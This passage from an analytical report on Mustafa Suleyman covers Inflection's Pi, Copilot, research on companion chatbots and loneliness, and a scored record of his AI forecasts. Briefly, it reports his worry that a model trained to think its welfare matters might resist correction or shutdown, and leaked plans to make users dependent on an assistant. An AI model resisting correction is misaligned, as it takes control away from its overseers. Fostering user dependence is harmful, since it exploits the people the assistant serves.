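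Suleyman explained his decision to Patel that December. He said competitors were going to invest "for years and years and years" and keep their products free, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made him an offer he couldn't refuse. Microsoft would let him pursue the same companion with hundreds of millions of users. It suits Suleyman to blame the market rather than the product, but his explanation fits the other evidence fairly well. Inflection had planned to charge a subscription and still had not settled on a price on 7 March. It would have been charging for something that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft gave away.

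It also means the business model failed before anyone could test it. Suleyman had told Kahn that users should pay so that the company's interests would match theirs. If rivals can afford to give a similar product away for years, a company that relies on its users' money starts at a disadvantage. The public benefit structure obliged directors to consider the people who relied on Pi, but it did not give those people a say in whether the team that built it should leave.

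### Pi after Suleyman

Pi survived, although Fortune had reasonably called it "soon-to-be-extinct" on the day of the deal. In *Redefining the Future of AI*, White (2024) announced that Inflection would sell its technology to developers and businesses, with personalities to match their brands. The company took Pi off WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger in May, Neowin reported, and in August it announced a cap on free messages. White told Axios that until very recently Inflection had considered phasing out the consumer version.

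White gave users a different explanation from Suleyman's. In *The Future of Pi*, he said people were increasingly getting the most value from Pi in their work. Inflection had just begun selling to employers, so it had a commercial reason to say this, but it may also be true. A year after the deal, Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) described a company focused on practical business uses and less on pursuing superintelligence.

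Pi was still running in 2026. In July, Inflection AI (2026) announced improvements to its voice and memory, along with reminders, to-do lists and shopping tools, a modest version of the assistant Suleyman had promised. It also launched Pi Journeys, an experimental service for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative. The company now described its technology as "custom fine-tuned models", meaning existing models that it had trained further. It gave no user figures.

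### What Copilot inherited

When Microsoft hired Pi's makers, it also got their idea of what a chatbot should be like. Suleyman told Patel that he wanted Copilot to become a true companion with a lasting relationship to its users. He expected that every model would be able to provide accurate information, so people would choose an assistant for its personality, tone and emotional intelligence. He had started Pi with the same expectation. Microsoft gave Copilot a voice in a large redesign that autumn, and he was working to bring that voice to Bing and MSN.

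The business model changed when Suleyman moved to Microsoft. At Pi's launch he had told Konrad that large rivals such as Google had "their own objectives", including advertising, online sales and keeping users engaged, while Pi would be aligned only to its user. Nineteen months later he was running an advertising business. He told Patel that he spent over half his time on Bing, that AI was making its ads more relevant, and that his division had a lot of useful data about ads and consumer behaviour. He also said that people expect a company to use their data in ways that "singularly benefit them", although better-targeted ads are also meant to benefit the advertisers who pay for them.

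IBTimes UK's *'Saying the Quiet Part Out Loud'* (2026) reports that leaked internal Microsoft documents set out a strategy to make users dependent on Scout, another of the company's AI assistants. Suleyman had given up the consumer products before the report appeared in June 2026, so it is weak evidence about his own intentions. It is better evidence of how hard it would be, inside a large software company, to keep to his 2023 aim of doing the opposite of maximising engagement.

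### Does a companion serve its user?

Pi was free to use. Investors covered the cost, and some of them, especially Microsoft, had their own plans for the technology. Suleyman told Axios that he would love to charge people for progress, for example when they reached a goal they had set in Pi. This was a better idea than a flat subscription, because Inflection would have earned more by helping people finish tasks than by keeping them talking. But Inflection would have needed a reliable way to tell whether Pi had caused the progress, and people could still have turned to a free chatbot.

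Inflection held the data that users shared with Pi, which Suleyman called "a private place to think". He told No Priors that many people volunteered a huge amount of personal information. He hoped that Pi would eventually remember all of a user's preferences, habits and relationships, and he expected some people to connect their email and documents. The privacy had limits from the start. When Konrad tried Pi before its launch, Inflection gave him a list of anonymised questions from past users to choose from. From August 2024, people could download their conversations and take them to another service. This protected users by making it easier to leave, but downloading a copy did not delete Inflection's.

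Research on whether this kind of companionship helps people is mixed so far. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. It helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Because the researchers assigned people to these activities at random, the chatbot probably caused the improvement. But the longest experiment lasted a week, and the lasting relationship Suleyman wanted could turn out differently.

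A longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice seemed better than text at first for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day also tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. Participants chose how much to use it, so this correlation doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how they would have done without one.

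Surveys have the same problem. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personalities. Users with fewer human relationships were more likely to go there for companionship, and those who went for companionship reported lower well-being. This could be because companions do harm or because unhappy people go looking for comfort. Inflection's own 2026 market research found that consumers wanted AI to be, among other things, a coach or mentor, which shows demand but not benefit.

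Suleyman's claim that a companion can help a lonely person is therefore plausible, at least in the short run. His larger claim, that it would make people kinder and better connected to others, has much less evidence behind it. A good test would be to randomly give some people a companion and others none, follow both groups for many months, and count how often they saw their friends.

### A companion that should not seem conscious

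In March 2024 an Axios reporter asked Pi whether there was any ability it wished it had. Pi replied that it sometimes wished it could truly experience emotions. "We should rein that in," Suleyman said of the reply, adding that Pi should have answered that it had no desires or motivations.

He developed the point in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He worried about what he called seemingly conscious AI, a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it has any inner life. He thought developers could build one within a few years using existing methods, and that many people would then believe it was conscious. Some would campaign for its rights, which he saw as a distraction from the welfare of people and animals. He wanted companies to design AI that does not claim feelings or a self.

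Suleyman's list of what would make an AI seem conscious included fluent language, an empathetic personality and memory, all of which Inflection had deliberately built into Pi. He argues that warmth is acceptable as long as the AI doesn't claim an inner life. A designer can train a chatbot not to say "I wish", but it is less clear that this would stop users from thinking it is conscious. People name their cars and apologise to furniture, and a machine that remembers their troubles and asks about them gives them much more reason to believe it has a mind.

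Anthropic treats the question of whether Claude is conscious as open and takes some precautions in case it is. In August 2025, for instance, it gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Suleyman's warning about control is serious, because a model trained to think its own welfare matters might resist being corrected or switched off. But his argument is about the consequences of believing that an AI is conscious, and that belief could be dangerous and still be true. If an AI ever could suffer, training every model to deny it would make the suffering harder to discover.

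Anthropic's approach has a related weakness, because a model trained on documents about its possible welfare will tend to talk about it. Neither company can learn much about consciousness by asking its model. For example, if Inflection had made Suleyman's correction to Pi, Pi would have told the next reporter that it had no desires, because Suleyman had decided it should say so.

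## His forecasts compared with events

### How to score a forecast

To score one of Suleyman's forecasts, a reader needs his exact words, the date he said them, the date by which he expected the event, and a test that others could apply. Many of his forecasts lack at least one of these. For example, Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) reported his view that AI could replicate human intelligence within three years. The article gives only the reporter's paraphrase, and the word "could" makes the forecast compatible with almost anything that had happened by September 2026.

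The table lists his main forecasts in the order they fell due.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive order will enshrine the voluntary safety commitments | October 2023 | December 2023 | President Biden signed an order on 30 October 2023 | Came true |
| Inflection will beat GPT-4 "on every benchmark" | October 2023 | End of 2023 | Inflection put its March 2024 model at about 94% of GPT-4's average | Failed |
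| Inflection will have models 100 times larger than the frontier | September 2023 | March 2025 | Its March 2024 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute | Failed |
| An AI could "plausibly" pass the modern Turing test with minor human oversight | Mid-2023 | Mid-2025 | No known pass, but "plausibly" allows for that | Too vague to score |
| Models will start to use tools, send emails and make calls | October 2023 | October 2025 | Companies released such agents in 2025 | Came true |
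| Hallucinations will be largely eliminated | October 2023 | October 2025 | Leading models still made up answers | Failed |
| Human-level AI is possible | September 2023 | September 2026 | No agreed test | Too vague to score |
| Developers will train models 1,000 times larger | September 2023 | September 2026 | The usual growth rate gives about 100 times | Failed |
| An AI will pass the modern Turing test | February 2026 | End of 2026 | A few weeks remain | Not yet due |
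| AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | | Not yet due |
| Open models will stay two to three years behind the frontier | September 2023 | September 2028 | The gap shrank to months | Failed |
| Models will be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 | October 2023 | October 2028 | | Not yet due |
| AGI will arrive in two to ten years | December 2024 | December 2026 to December 2034 | | Not yet due |
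| Superintelligence is "just around the corner" | June 2026 | No date | | Too vague to score |
| Strict licensing of AI is inevitable | 2023 | No date | | Too vague to score |

Only two of the seven scored forecasts came true. That is a poor record, though it probably looks worse than it is because reporters tend to repeat an executive's boldest claims. Both successful forecasts come from a talk on 12 October 2023, transcribed by The Economic Club of New York (2023). Suleyman said that Pi had intelligence and emotional intelligence but no "AQ", or actions quotient, and that models would begin to act within two years. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, within that period, in January 2025.

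### How large the models became

Suleyman told Axios that developers would welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so a model 100 times larger would take about 2.1 × 10²⁷. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 24 times as many as GPT-4.

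Developers now rarely publish their training compute, so the size of the largest training runs of 2026 is uncertain. But Epoch found that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have arrived about three years after GPT-4, between January and July 2026.

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that developers would train models 1,000 times larger within three years, but the same growth rate gives an increase of only 64 to 125 times over that period. A run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need nearly seven million of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed. Newer chips would reduce that number, but a run of this size by September 2026 is still very unlikely.

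This forecast also probably conflicts with another from the same interview. Suleyman said a single training run costing $10 billion was at least five years away, and that each new generation of chips gave two to three times more computing per dollar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. A thousandfold increase would then cost over $100 billion at 2023 prices, and still about $11 billion even if two new generations of chips each tripled the computing per dollar.

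His forecast for Inflection was even less realistic. He told Wiblin that people could work out from the company's chips what it would be able to train. The 22,000 H100s he expected by December 2023 could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, again at 40% of peak, which is six or seven times the compute used to train GPT-4. To reach 100 times in the same period, Inflection would have needed about 15 times as many chips.

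By February 2026 Suleyman was forecasting a further thousandfold increase in compute over the next three years, according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a summary of his *Financial Times* interview. He had given the same multiple and time span in 2023.

Size was also a worse guide than he expected to which developers could build capable models. He told The Economic Club of New York that American export controls would make it impossible for China to train "a GPT5", and that Chinese developers were already struggling to train a GPT-4. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. DeepSeek had trained it on weakened H800 chips, with roughly a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

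If "a GPT5" meant a model ten times larger than GPT-4, as it did elsewhere in his talk, he may have been right for some time. But DeepSeek didn't need a model that large, and it published V3's parameters for anyone to download. The best open models are now Chinese and trail the frontier by months. This may be his most important mistake for containment, because he was counting on two or three years between when a dangerous ability first appeared and when everybody had it.

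### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Suleyman posted on Twitter in 2023 that developers would largely eliminate hallucinations by 2025. In October 2023, he told the Economic Club that this would "probably" happen in the next two years.

In September 2025, a month before the two years were up, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that models keep making things up partly because the usual tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI reported that on a set of short factual questions, a small version of GPT-5 answered 26% wrongly and declined to answer 52%, while an older model of similar size answered 75% wrongly.

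The questions were chosen to be hard, and models make far fewer mistakes in ordinary use. So Suleyman was right that the problem would shrink, but hallucinations have not been largely eliminated if a model is wrong more often than it is right. In June 2026 he told Decoder that "we've minimized the hallucinations", a weaker claim that is much easier to defend.

### The modern Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, wanted to judge an AI by what it could do. Analytics India Magazine quotes his instruction to the machine: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. According to Fortune (2023), the AI would invent a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and list the item for sale.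 Suleyman told Marketplace that the money mattered only as a measure of progress.

Suleyman's test is much better than most definitions of AGI because a bank statement would show most of the result. However, its terms leave some doubt about what counts as making $1 million. The Decoder, a news site unrelated to Patel's podcast, described the goal as a $1 million profit, but turning $100,000 into $1 million means a gain of $900,000, and a shop can "make" $1 million in sales while losing money. Suleyman also allowed a person to register the company and manage its bank account, which he counted as minor oversight.

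Two experiments are similar enough to what he forecast to allow a comparison. In Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and set prices, but customers talked it into discounts, and it bought metal cubes that it then sold at a loss. A second phase later that year, with newer models and a more staff-like structure, mostly stopped the losses. The other experiment, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, is a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year.

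| | Modern Turing test | Project Vend, first phase | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | About $1,000 | $500, simulated |
| Goal or result | $1 million | Under $800 | About $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025); about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Time | A few months | About a month | A simulated year |
| Product | The AI invents one | Existing snacks, drinks and novelties | Existing goods |
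| Human help | Company registration, banking | Staff restocked the shop | None inside the simulation |

Claude Opus 4.6 multiplied its money by 16, more than the tenfold increase Suleyman asked for. But it started with $500 in a simulated market, and a strategy that turns $500 into $8,000 with one vending machine won't necessarily work with 200 times the capital. Neither experiment required the AI to invent a product and have it manufactured, which is probably the hardest part of his test.

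Suleyman has moved his forecast later, then earlier. In 2023 he thought it plausible that a model would pass the test within two years. By December 2025 he expected this to take another two years, until around 2027, according to notes on a podcast interview in *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). Two months later he told the *Financial Times* that models would pass during 2026.

He made an easier forecast that same December. Asked in Bloomberg (2025) whether an autonomous agent could be buying the interviewer's Christmas presents a year later, he was "pretty certain" it would be. That year ends this month. An agent that fills a basket and waits for approval would satisfy most shoppers, but neither he nor the interviewer defined "autonomous", so it is unclear whether such an agent would count.

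### AGI, sooner and later

The estimate of "two to ten years" for AGI came partly from Patel. In the December 2024 interview, Suleyman told The Verge that AGI could not be built on Nvidia's GB200 chips but was plausible within two to five more hardware generations, each taking 18 to 24 months. That works out to three to ten years. Patel asked, "So between two and 10 years, you think?" and Suleyman accepted the range. Under either range, he no longer expected AGI by September 2026, the date implied by the Marketplace article.

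Patel doubted that the technology was heading there. He said he had not seen language models come up with creative ideas of their own, as a very good human worker would. Suleyman replied that producing an answer nobody had produced before was the beginning of creativity, but conceded that it was "kind of an open question" whether models could do this unprompted. When Patel returned to the subject in 2026, Suleyman thought AGI or superintelligence would probably need a couple more big breakthroughs.

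In between, he had given his shortest forecast in February 2026, when he told the *Financial Times* that "professional-grade AGI", a system able to do most of what an ordinary professional does each day, was 12 to 18 months away. He expected teams of such systems to be able to run large institutions within two or three years. In 2024 he had thought AI would be able to do most knowledge work in five to ten years.

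AI did improve quickly in those 14 months, so an earlier date might be a reasonable response to the evidence. But "professional-grade AGI" excludes the physical work that had made him cautious, so it is hard to tell how much of the change reflects AI's progress and how much reflects a different definition. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said people used AGI and superintelligence "fairly interchangeably". By June 2026 he was telling Patel that human-level performance across most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence", though he had said earlier in the same conversation that superintelligence was just around the corner. The two statements are consistent only if he meant that superintelligence was still some way off.

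Patel also asked how Suleyman knew that AI had reached human level in conversation. Suleyman cited the hundreds of millions of people who found chatbots useful, and a daily briefing that his assistant wrote better than his chief of staff could. Patel objected that summarising email and supporting someone through a crisis were different tasks. The popularity of chatbots shows that people get something from them, but not whether a good human adviser would have done better.

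### Tasks and jobs

Suleyman's best-known forecast came from the same *Financial Times* interview. Referring to the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. In May, UTS (2026) published a reply by a critic who took him to mean that AI would completely absorb these workers' jobs.

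Patel read the sentence back to him in June and asked whether lawyers would have jobs in a year. Suleyman answered that a job consists of many tasks, that labour economists have long separated the two, and that automating some tasks leaves people more time for judgement. Patel said Suleyman had not made that distinction in the sentence and asked again whether he stood by the timeline. Suleyman never gave a direct answer. He said people could quibble over whether it would take a few years, a decade or 20 years, but that AI would automate more and more work.

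Suleyman was right that he had said "tasks." He suggested that the distinction between tasks and jobs had been too subtle for the *Financial Times*, but the headline that The Verge links to also refers to white-collar *tasks*. So Okemwa was too quick to call the interview a reversal. But Patel was more convincing about what the forecast implies. If AI fully automates most of what lawyers do, their jobs will be very different, and law firms may well need fewer of them unless demand for legal work grows.

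The best current measure of this kind of ability comes from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 150 hours, nearly four working weeks, by August 2027, when Suleyman's 18 months end.

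That is very fast progress, and it makes his forecast more plausible than it seemed in February. But most of METR's tasks involve software, where a computer can often check the answer. Patel made this point about law, joking that a judge who finds a mistake can send you to jail. An AI that succeeds half the time also hasn't fully automated a task, because someone still has to find its failures.

Employment figures bear on his assurance that roles need not disappear, though they can't settle a forecast about tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement overall. The Banque de France (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall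 in total headcount. According to Head Topics (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result suggests that something besides AI, perhaps a weak economy, explains part of the fall. All three results are compatible with companies keeping their experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. If companies are doing this, Suleyman's distinction will be much more reassuring to people who already have a job than to those looking for their first.

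### Was regulation easy?

In 2023 Suleyman posted on Twitter that "strict licensing and regulation is also inevitable". He told MIT Technology Review, in *DeepMind's cofounder* (2023), that people were panicking about nothing and that "we're totally going to be able to regulate it." As evidence he said that there was minimal fraud or crime online and that it was hard to buy drugs or weapons there. The magazine noted in a correction to the interview that, by some estimates, the cost of cybercrime in the United States had risen more than a hundredfold in a decade.

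Regulation at the time consisted mainly of promises. The White House commitments of July 2023 included security testing by outsiders and ways for third parties to report weaknesses. Suleyman told the Economic Club that companies should also be required to spend 20% of their research budgets on safety, with auditors to check.

Biden's order of October 2023 was a step in that direction. It required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's compute, so the government became involved well before models were 100 times larger. Suleyman had predicted the order correctly, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

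The European Union passed a law that has lasted longer. The draft that Fortune (2023) described that September would have made developers share what data they trained on and severely restricted facial recognition. The final AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a licence to train or release one. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The first of these duties had been due in August 2026. Europe's rules are binding and fairly broad, but they have not been quick or easy to apply.

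The United States has come closer to licensing, in a way Suleyman did not describe. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted Washington to use Nvidia's chips to make the rest of the world follow its rules on AI. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department then used export controls against an American laboratory, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare (October 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

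Suleyman's forecast that licensing would come looks better now than it did when Trump revoked Biden's order, but his confidence that it would be straightforward does not. He had compared AI with aviation, where a manufacturer can read the safety standards before it builds an aircraft. But in early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI.
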